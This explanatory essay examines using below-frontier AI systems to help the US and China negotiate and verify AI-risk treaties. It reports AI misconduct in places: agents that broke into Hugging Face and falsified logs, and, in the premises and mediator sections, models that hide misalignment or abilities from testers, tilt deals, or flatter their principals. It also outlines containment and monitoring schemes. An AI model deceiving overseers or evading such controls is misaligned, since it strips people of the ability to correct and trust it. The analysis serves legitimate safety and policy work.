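# Using less capable AI systems to help states negotiate and verify agreements on AI risk

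## The coordination problem and the proposal to use weaker AI

A few researchers have proposed that AI systems could help rival states agree on limits to dangerous AI development and then check that each state keeps to them. A narrower version of the proposal would use systems deliberately weaker than the best ones for this work. The rationale is that a weaker system can do less harm if something goes wrong. The states that matter most are the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and do not much trust each other.

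A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next. A below-frontier system is one that people deliberately keep less capable than the frontier models of its date, for instance by using an older or smaller model or by restricting its tools.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Governments got a concrete case to worry about in 2026, when nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, according to a Reuters report carried by Voice of America. Researchers who worry about misalignment fear a similar failure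 in a system too capable for people to stop, which is one of the main reasons for wanting limits on frontier models.

Verification is the process by which one party to an agreement gains justified confidence that another is complying. It relies on compliance claims, which are specific, checkable statements that a party makes under the agreement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) gives some examples. A developer might claim that a certain set of computers only runs finished models and trains no new ones, that the model running there is a particular one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Ideally, outsiders could check such a claim without seeing the developer's customer data or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea,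 but its examples show how narrow a useful claim has to be.

### Why two states may keep racing

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint (holding AI development within some limit) and racing. The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing, because a state that races alone gains a military and economic lead. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing, because falling behind alone is the worst outcome. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't solve it, because a state that expected the other to keep its promise would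 gain most by breaking its own.

With verification, each state agrees to restrain itself as long as the other does. If one cheats, the other detects it with probability *p*, early enough to start racing too. A cheating state still gets 4 if undetected but only 1 if detected. The expected payoff from cheating on an honest partner is therefore 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, compared with 3 for honesty. Honesty has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one third.

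A state also has to fear honouring a deal that the other side is breaking. An honest state with a cheating partner gets *p* on average (1 if it finds out in time, 0 if it does not), which is less than the 1 it would have got by racing from the start. A state now does best by being honest if it expects the other to be honest, but it still does best by cheating if it expects the other to cheat.

Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B keeping its word. A's expected payoff is then 3*q* + *p*(1 − *q*) if it is honest and (4 − 3*p*)*q* + (1 − *q*) if it cheats, so A does better by being honest when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(2*p*). Better verification therefore reduces how much rivals need to trust each other. If the checks catch 40% of cheating, A has to be more than 75% sure of B before it signs. If they catch 80%, that threshold falls to 12.5%.

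Among other things, the model leaves out that a false alarm can wreck an agreement both sides were keeping, and that a true alarm is of little use if it comes after one side has built an unassailable lead. The table also makes a more basic assumption, that both governments prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which is not obvious. President Trump told a press conference on 20 November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI), although he also said that the two countries could work together on safeguards (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued the same day that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions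 should involve humans, Bessent says*). That is roughly the reasoning in the table's right-hand column, where a state races because it expects its rival to.

Prominent Chinese AI experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, though they favoured cooperating with the United States on safety. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish report on the forum, *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, puts development above everything else and would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. If a government prefers an open race to general restraint, better verification will not change that preference. But the payoffs may differ for a limit as narrow as Gao's, which covers the systems that both sides have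 reason to fear.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their existing trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments committed to continuing their dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to a channel for telling each other about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

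Neither commitment includes verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that they are not arms control and should be judged as confidence-building measures, which are non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. In the model above, such steps might raise *q* a little but have almost no effect on *p*.

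Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. He also expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Any stronger agreement would face a more severe version of this problem. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, suggested that September's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve together. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe that it can catch up.

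The plans for November were modest. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was operational.

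Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained in public how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. As it stands, the agreement would make a poor compliance claim, because the governments have yet to settle what counts as a major operation, and an outsider would struggle to tell an officer who weighed a machine's recommendation from one who merely clicked on it.

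The dialogue was due the following week. UDN's Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, and Caixin's 24 November opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. There is no known public account of the session, so it is unclear whether it took place and, if it did, what it produced.

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support work on tools to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development at the frontier. Amodo sees verification technology as the natural answer, because it would let the United States and China slow down together without having to take each other's word.

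### Where the idea of using AI came from

Some verification tools, such as devices that tap network traffic or measure a data centre's power use, are ordinary engineering and need no AI. But Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggested, in work written in 2024 and posted in 2025, that AI could review sensitive material for a treaty. A state might let a machine read material it would never show a foreign inspector, provided the machine reported only its conclusion.

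Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made a broader case in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published in March 2025 by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. "Existential" risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt observe that some applications of AI could reduce the dangers that other AI creates, and argue that people can develop those applications sooner. For example, people could collect specialised training data, build tests of how well a system negotiates, or steer computing power towards the applications that matter most.

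The gain in time might be only a few months, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it could still matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly, because a protective capability may then arrive before the danger it addresses. They add that one actor can often speed up a helpful tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require consensus. This is attractive for a world stuck in the bottom right corner of the payoff table, because a state can build tools for negotiating and verifying an agreement before any other state is willing to make one.

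Three of the uses they describe bear directly on a treaty between rivals:

- Negotiation: an AI system could search a large range of possible deals for ones that every party prefers to racing, even when time is short or there are many parties.
- Information sharing: an AI system could process each side's confidential information and release only what the parties had agreed to reveal.
- Verification: an AI system could improve monitoring, or serve as an arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak what it examines.

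Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt go further and suggest that sufficiently robust systems could enforce certain treaty provisions. They also warn that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and hold power at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or could lock in choices before humanity is wise enough to make them well.

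AI is both what the treaty would limit and the proposed tool for drafting and enforcing it. If frontier models need a treaty because they may pursue aims that nobody intended, they are a poor choice for checking compliance with it. A misaligned model could tilt the terms of a deal or approve a data centre that should fail inspection, and the people relying on it might never find out. But refusing all help from AI would mean giving up tools that might make cheating easier to catch. A below-frontier system seems to offer a solution, if it can be good enough to compare draft texts or read the records of a training run and still too limited to cause a catastrophe.

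The literature seldom specifies a deliberately weaker AI system for negotiating or verifying agreements. Forethought's essay does not ask for one, and part of its argument favors more capable systems, since what is technically feasible may change so fast that a tool that keeps up with the frontier can do far more than one that lags by months. Anyone who proposes a weaker tool has to show that it would still be good enough for treaty work despite that lag.

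## What counts as a less capable system, and the argument for using one

A system can be weaker than the best models in at least five ways, and each makes it safer for a different reason. People worried about misalignment have reason to ask what a system knows, how well it plans, and which people, networks and machines its output can affect.

| Limitation | What it mainly removes | What it leaves |
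|---|---|---|
| Older general model | Recent knowledge and the latest gains in planning | Broad knowledge, persuasive writing, whatever reach its users give it |
| Smaller model | Many stored facts, some ability to plan long tasks | General skills, which may be good |
| Narrow classifier | Open-ended planning and most reach | Mistakes, and any hidden rule its makers trained into it |
| No tools or lasting memory | Direct reach, and plans that span several sessions | Knowledge, planning within a session, influence over the reader |
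| Treaty cap | Abilities above the cap | Everything below it |

An older general model is the easiest option to obtain, and it has a track record. By the time two governments adopted one, the public might have spent a year or more trying to make it misbehave. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, one commenter puts the chance of extinction or lost human control at 98% if AI companies carry on as they are. Even so, the commenter would let models already in wide use keep running, reasoning that they probably can't contribute to a loss of control however people combine them. This is one person's judgement rather than a test result.

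A smaller model has fewer weights and so stores fewer facts. How much else it loses depends on when it was trained. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. On that trend, a small model can match a much larger one from a few years earlier, so we can tell little about a model's danger from its size unless we also know when it was trained.

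A narrow classifier takes an input and returns one of a few labels. For example, it might read a record of chip activity and label it "training" or "not training". For safety, it matters whether the model ever learned to do anything else. A large general model restricted to printing only "pass" or "fail" looks like a classifier from outside, but it still has all its knowledge and could still lie.

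An AI system without tools or lasting memory can only answer the person using it. This severely limits its ability to hack, but only mildly limits its ability to persuade. An AI mediator is useful only if it influences its readers, because they are the people writing the treaty.

A treaty cap differs because it limits what anyone may build. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban, enforced by an international agency, on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. If such a cap held, the best permitted model would be the frontier model, and it would be weak only compared with models that someone could have built without the cap.

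A cautious designer would combine several of these limits. An AI inspector might be an older model that runs offline, retains nothing between cases, and returns only a verdict.

### An old model with many tools

A model that was at the frontier eighteen months ago may no longer be a weak system if it has a web browser, a place to run code and notes that persist between sessions, and if a thousand copies of it run for a week.

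Repeated attempts alone can make a model much more likely to succeed at a task. Suppose it succeeds in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. To use that success, the model must also be able to recognize it. Real attempts are not fully independent, and repetition doesn't help with a task the model can never do. Breaking into a computer often produces a recognizable success, because an intruder can tell when it has gained access. Negotiation usually doesn't, because a model can draft a hundred versions of a clause without learning which one both governments would accept. Reading a developer's logs for signs of cheating falls in between, since a person can check a discrepancy once the model has pointed it out. Long running times may therefore add more to some dangerous skills than to the diplomatic skills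 a treaty needs, though this is an inference from how the tasks work, and no experiment has settled it.

The draft treaties mostly regulate training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would treat any further training of a pre-treaty model as "post-training" and ban it above 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation). The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. A state could therefore take an old model, wrap it in better software and run it for longer without crossing a training limit. A general clause would still forbid pursuing superintelligence by any means, but a system that isn't superintelligent could still do a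 great deal of harm.

Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that made much better use of computation after training could threaten the whole agreement, perhaps with little notice.

The label "less capable" should apply to the whole system, including its tools, memory, permissions, running time and number of copies. If any of these changes, the earlier safety test no longer covers the system. For example, an old model that reads one document offline is below the frontier in a useful sense, but the same model with a browser and a week to work is a different system and needs a new safety test.

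### How far behind is "behind"?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reports a "time horizon" for each model. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A few months later, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also corrected its method in March, which cut recent values by up to 20%. Still, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly ninety times GPT-4's, and within months it was less than half that of Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model.

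Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. It rose from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimates that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier by about four months, which is roughly five points. A government that used the best open model as its "weaker" system would therefore be using a system quite close to the frontier.

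Neither measure shows whether a model would be good at verifying a treaty. The AI Futures Project considers METR's trend, though flawed, the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, but coding is quite different from diplomacy.

Two policies for using a weaker system are easy to confuse. Under a fixed lag, the treaty system always stays a set time behind the frontier, such as four months, so it eventually reaches every dangerous level of capability that the frontier reaches. Under a fixed level, the parties freeze the system. It never reaches a new danger level as long as its tools and permissions stay the same, but it falls another 14 or 15 points behind the frontier each year. If two governments had frozen GPT-5 for treaty work in August 2025, they would have had the best model in the world that month and one 17 points behind thirteen months later. If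 safety is the reason for using a weaker system, the parties need a fixed level, because a fixed lag only delays dangerous capabilities.

### What two proposed agreements would leave running

MIRI's proposed agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP of computation. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models in monitored data centres, and the agreement would allow for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

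Many existing models were trained with more compute than the prohibition would allow. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep running it, but nobody could train a successor at the same scale. At first, the strongest systems available for treaty work would therefore be those that existed when the agreement began.

That could change fairly quickly. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a run at the 10^24 limit would match R1's scale, in today's terms, after about fifteen months. The agreement would also let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. To keep capability at the same level under that trend, the limit would have to fall below two chips within two years. This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, though they say they are not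 excited about doing so.

Scher and colleagues would leave existing models running because they think those models lack the capacity to disempower humanity. They do not think today's training methods produce agents that people could trust not to do so if the agents were capable of it. The date of signing therefore matters a good deal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a trained model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more invasive. They wrote before the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, which was not catastrophic but makes "whatever already exists" look less safe than it did a year earlier.

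Building an AI inspector specifically for a treaty might require an exception to the treaty's rules. The annotated treaty draft would let two thirds of its Executive Council authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, including training above the normal limit under international oversight. An inspector isn't among the listed examples but could plausibly qualify.

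"Plan A" limits capability instead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommended scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese account of the plan, they pause developing new models while people continue to use existing ones. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes what follows in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies resume training in monitored data centres under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and spend about a decade using those systems to work on alignment.

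These capped systems would still be capable by present standards and could do most white-collar jobs. Alexander gives two reasons to think people could use them safely. The first is that AI systems may become less aligned gradually as they approach superintelligence, in which case expert-level ones might be only partly misaligned. The second, and the main protection, is containment. The data centres would have so little outgoing bandwidth that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to human monitors. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

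In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts the plan. He still endorses it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

Inspectors can check a limit on computation by counting it, but the same amount of computation produces more capable systems every year. A ceiling on capability targets what people fear, but someone has to measure a model's capability before the model becomes dangerous.

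### The argument in four premises

The case for using a weaker system in treaty work needs four claims:

1. Some level of capability is enough to do the job.
2. The danger of catastrophe begins only above that level.
3. Tests can locate both levels well enough to tell them apart.
4. States will keep the system between them.

The first two claims are that a safe and useful range exists, and the other two are that governments can find it and stay inside it. If *U* is the lowest useful level and *D* the lowest dangerous one, the range has width *D* − *U*. Tests have errors, so the usable part is narrower. If, for illustration, the range were 10 points wide on Epoch's index and each boundary could be off by 4, only 2 points would be usable, which is less than two months of progress at the frontier.

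Both boundaries depend on more than the model. *U* is lower for comparing two draft texts than for auditing the code of a training run, so the range could exist for one task but not another. Specialised training of the sort that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend could lower *U* further. *D* depends on what surrounds the system, and rises when engineers remove its network connection and falls when they restore it.

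The obvious objection is that capability isn't a single quantity. A model may be a poor negotiator and an excellent hacker, and an index that averages the two will hide the difference. There may then be no overall level of capability that is high enough for the work and low enough to be safe. Defenders of the idea can reply that the limits should apply to particular dangerous abilities. Plan A goes some way towards this. Researchers would deliberately create misaligned models under tight control, measure how well they hack and manipulate people, and make sure that those skills fall short of what an escape would need. This works best when the dangerous skills overlap little with the useful ones, and for an AI inspector they may overlap a lot. To see whether a developer has tampered with its training code, a model has to understand how people hide things in code, which would also help it hide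 things itself. A separate limit on hacking might therefore make the inspector less useful. Classifiers and offline models avoid part of this difficulty because they restrict how a model can use its skills and leave the skills intact.

Tests can also miss an ability because the testers haven't found the prompt or tool that brings it out, or because the model is hiding it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a capable model which understood its own situation might realise that it was misaligned and hide this until hiding it no longer mattered. A developer who waits to see failures before fixing them would discover the misalignment too late.

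A weaker system's clearest advantage is that it should find sustained deception harder, because deception takes skill and the system plans badly. People have also had time to observe how an older model behaves in public use. But the advantage shrinks as the level of capability needed for the work rises, and public use gives little evidence of how a model would behave with access to a rival's military secrets, since ordinary users have never given it any. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should set limits conservatively because there are no reliable forecasting methods. That makes sense for a cap that applies to everyone, but a more conservative limit on a treaty tool also brings it closer to being unable to do the job.

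States will also feel pressure to upgrade, because a frozen system looks worse every year and each state will worry that its rival's newer models can outwit it. Companies that support slowing down have so far offered fairly little. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training its next flagship model, while smaller research projects continued. At recent rates, models gain less than two points on Epoch's index in six weeks. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but these would still allow systems far more capable than any that someone would choose for being weak. Alexander points out that agreements also expire or collapse. The START nuclear treaties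 between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Hardware could make upgrading harder. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, during which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run them. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, described the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The run-only chips could also be designed to run only approved models. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the same group, describes chips with a particular model's weights built into the circuit. Few companies want these chips today because a better model soon makes them obsolete.

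That drawback would be useful in a treaty system. If two states built their inspector into such a chip, neither could improve it secretly, because any upgrade would mean replacing equipment that both sides could see. The two governments could still agree to install a more capable chip. Nobody appears to have tried such an inspector for an agreement between rivals.

### Is a safe system too weak to matter?

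In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that any AI strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI would itself be dangerous. He said nobody had named a way to do this with a weaker, safe system because there isn't one. If a weak system were enough, he added, people could presumably do it already.

Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about using AI to solve alignment. Early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them carries a greater risk of catastrophe.

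The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the contrary case in *AI for AI Safety* (2025). He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work enormously but could not disempower humanity given the precautions around them. AI labour could speed up alignment research, improve tests for danger and strengthen society's ability to hold development back. Each gain could make the next easier, so his case does not depend on one decisive act. Better precautions would also raise the level at which a system becomes dangerous, so work done within the sweet spot could widen it. Carlsmith accepts that this may not work, because tests may fail, systems may sabotage the research, or development may pass through the range too quickly for anyone to make much use of it.

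Carlsmith mainly has in mind frontier models at a certain stage, and his argument depends on them doing a great deal of difficult research. Treaty work may require less. States supply the force to stop prohibited development, so an AI inspector only has to make cheating easier to catch. In the simple model of two rival states, better detection sharply reduced how much each needed to trust the other. A modest tool could reduce that need enough for two governments to reach an agreement if they were already close.

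Yudkowsky's second point is harder to answer. The annotated treaty draft relies on chip inventories, satellites and human inspectors, not on help from AI. Scher and colleagues think that governments could verify such an agreement today and that political will is what's missing. If so, a weaker AI system would not address the main obstacle. The case for one is strongest where people cannot do the checking themselves, either because there is too much material to read in time or because neither state will let the other's inspectors see it.

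## Helping states negotiate

AI systems could play four roles in helping states negotiate. The roles differ in whom the system serves and how much it does on its own.

An AI system that prepares a delegation works for one government between negotiating sessions. It might compare draft texts, look for loopholes or play the other side in a rehearsal, and officials can ignore its output. An AI facilitator works for a whole group, collecting each member's views in private and summarising where they agree. An AI delegate bargains for one party, while an AI mediator hears all the parties and proposes terms without representing any of them.

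Businesses have gone further than diplomats in using AI to negotiate. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), Walmart began using an automated platform in 2022 to renegotiate contracts with suppliers it had too few staff to handle individually. The closest examples in diplomacy are tools that help facilitate discussion. In 2020 the office of the UN envoy for Yemen consulted more than 500 Yemenis in an online dialogue, using AI to sort their answers as they arrived. This is a much smaller role than proposing terms to two governments. In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which contains the most detailed design for AI delegates and mediators, the research group Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt such tools more slowly than business.

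### How delegates would bargain through a mediator

In Forethought's design, each party has its own delegate, and the delegates communicate through a neutral mediator. An invented bargain between the United States and China shows how this might work. Suppose both governments could accept a minimal deal with a loose limit on training, remote monitoring and no change to chip exports. Each government values this deal at 0, the same as no deal. They are considering three changes to it.

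| Change to the minimal deal | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| A strict training limit | 3 | −1 |
| On-site inspectors | 4 | −3 |
| More chip exports to China | −2 | 7 |

The delegates start by finding out what their own governments want. Each reads the relevant documents and questions officials about anything they leave unclear. Few officials could assign a numerical value to an inspection, but they could say whether they would accept one in return for a given quantity of chips, and a delegate could work out rough values from enough of these answers. Different parts of a government, such as the trade ministry and the army, may give different answers.

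Each delegate then privately tells the mediator what their side values. Both sides would need to be confident that the mediator would not leak what they told it. Forethought suggests that a trusted third party could run the mediator, or that it might run on transparent code with cryptographic protection when the stakes are higher.

The mediator now looks for terms both governments would accept. They wouldn't agree to any of the three changes on its own, because each leaves one of them worse off. Together, the changes are worth 5 to the United States (3 + 4 − 2) and 3 to China (−1 − 3 + 7). Negotiators call this kind of trade across issues logrolling.

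Three yes-or-no changes make only eight packages, which a diplomat could check by hand, but ten issues with five options each make nearly ten million. Searching them doesn't require a frontier model, or even a language model. Since 2010, researchers have held a yearly contest for programs that bargain over a fixed list of issues. Each program has a private scoring formula, much like a column of the table. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag et al., 2026) describes the fifteenth edition, in which programs handled several linked deals or ran concurrent negotiations in a simulated supply chain. A language model is more useful before the search, for turning what officials say into scores, and afterward, for turning a package into treaty text.

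Finally, the delegates take the proposal back to their governments and explain the trade-offs and why it would be hard to get more. The governments then decide whether to accept it. A delegate would consult its government earlier if something important came up and it wasn't confident of the government's view.

Forethought acknowledges that the security high-stakes talks would need isn't possible today, and that nobody yet knows how to make an AI delegate pursue its principal's real interests instead of pleasing the principal in the short term. For example, if a minister hopes the other side is about to give way, his delegate might well tell him that it is.

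### What no mediator can remove

The mediator found the good package because both delegates told the truth. Suppose China's delegate claims that on-site inspectors are worth −7 to China instead of −3. The full package now seems to leave China worse off (−1 − 7 + 7 = −1), so the mediator drops the inspectors and proposes the strict limit with the chip exports. China gets 6 instead of 3, and the United States gets 1 instead of 5. Now suppose the American delegate exaggerates too, hoping to concede less, and claims that the exports are worth −5 to the United States instead of −2. None of the eight packages appears to benefit both sides, so the talks fail, even though the full package would have given the United States 5 and China 3.

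Better design can't fully solve this problem, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved. They considered one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each privately knows what the object is worth to them, the two values are independent, and it is uncertain which of the two is higher. Ideally, a bargaining rule would have four properties:

- Efficiency: the two trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.
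- Honesty: each side does best by reporting its true value if the other side does.
- Voluntary participation: neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No subsidy: no outsider has to put in money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rule has all four properties. For any equilibrium of any procedure, there is an equivalent rule under which both sides report their values honestly, so the theorem applies to an AI mediator that holds a thousand private conversations as well as to two people haggling.

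The standard example shows how much is lost this way. The buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer submits a bid and, at the same time, the seller submits an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

The buyer has a reason to bid below *v*, since a lower bid means a lower price, and the seller has a reason to ask for more than *c*. In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which both sides shade their offers in a simple way, according to *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*:

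- bid = (2/3)*v* + 1/12
- asking price = (2/3)*c* + 1/4

Under the seller's formula, asking prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid *b* slightly, it makes a few more trades, each worth *v* − *b*, but pays half of the increase on every trade it would have made anyway. The number of those trades is proportional to *b* − 1/4. The buyer's best bid balances these two effects, so *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives the buyer's formula above. The same reasoning gives the seller's.

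Under these two formulas, the bid reaches the asking price only when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. If the object is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller, the buyer bids about 0.48 and the seller asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, even though both would have gained at a price of 0.50.

If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6. If only trades with a gap of at least 1/4 take place, the average gain is 9/64, or about 84% of that. No rule does better in this case without a subsidy or compulsion, so a smarter mediator could not recover the other 16%.

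The 16% loss understates how often talks fail. The buyer values the object more than the seller does in half of all cases, but the two sides trade in only 9/32 of all cases, so about 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. These are the deals with the least to gain, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing could easily be one of them. If Chris McGuire is right that September's modest results are close to the most the two countries can achieve together, the overlap between what they would accept is narrow, which makes private information more likely to prevent a deal.

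A mediator can get honest answers if it accepts fewer deals. Suppose it announces a price of 1/2 and each side says yes or no. Neither has any reason to lie, because its answer can't change the price. They trade only when *v* is above 1/2 and *c* is below it, so the average gain is 1/8, or 75% of the possible gain. The treaty equivalent is a single published package that both governments must accept or reject. Forethought hopes for something in between, where lying seldom helps a party, or where a party can't easily tell when it would.

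It is uncertain how much of this carries over to treaties. The theorem concerns one object and a price, whereas treaties have many terms and governments rarely pay each other in cash. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two assets instead of one, which it calls a minimal departure from the classical setting, and already needs three numbers to describe each side's private information. The theorem also assumes that each side values money the same whether or not it ends up with the object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) drops this assumption and finds that fully efficient trade is often possible, provided that what each side privately knows doesn't change its preferences too much.

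Another assumption is that nobody can check what the parties claim. If a mediator could examine the evidence for China's claim about the burden of inspections, exaggerating would be riskier. But part of that burden is political, and documents wouldn't show how large that part is. A mediator also can't find terms both sides would accept if none exist, though an honest search would reveal that sooner.

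### A mediator built on an old model

The strongest experimental evidence for AI mediation comes from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members then ranked those statements, criticised the top one in writing and received revised versions.

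In 75 groups, one participant competed with the machine as a mediator, after some training and with the promise of a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still agreed with them more after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would mediate better than an experienced diplomat.

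The discussions also changed some minds. After mediation, the gap between the larger and the smaller camp in a group widened by about eight percentage points on average, as people moved towards a common position. In one set of groups, the share in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. The revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers alone would give, about 36% when minorities averaged 29% of a group. But when a representative sample of 200 people discussed nine national questions, opinions on Brexit, where people were probably most entrenched, did not change.

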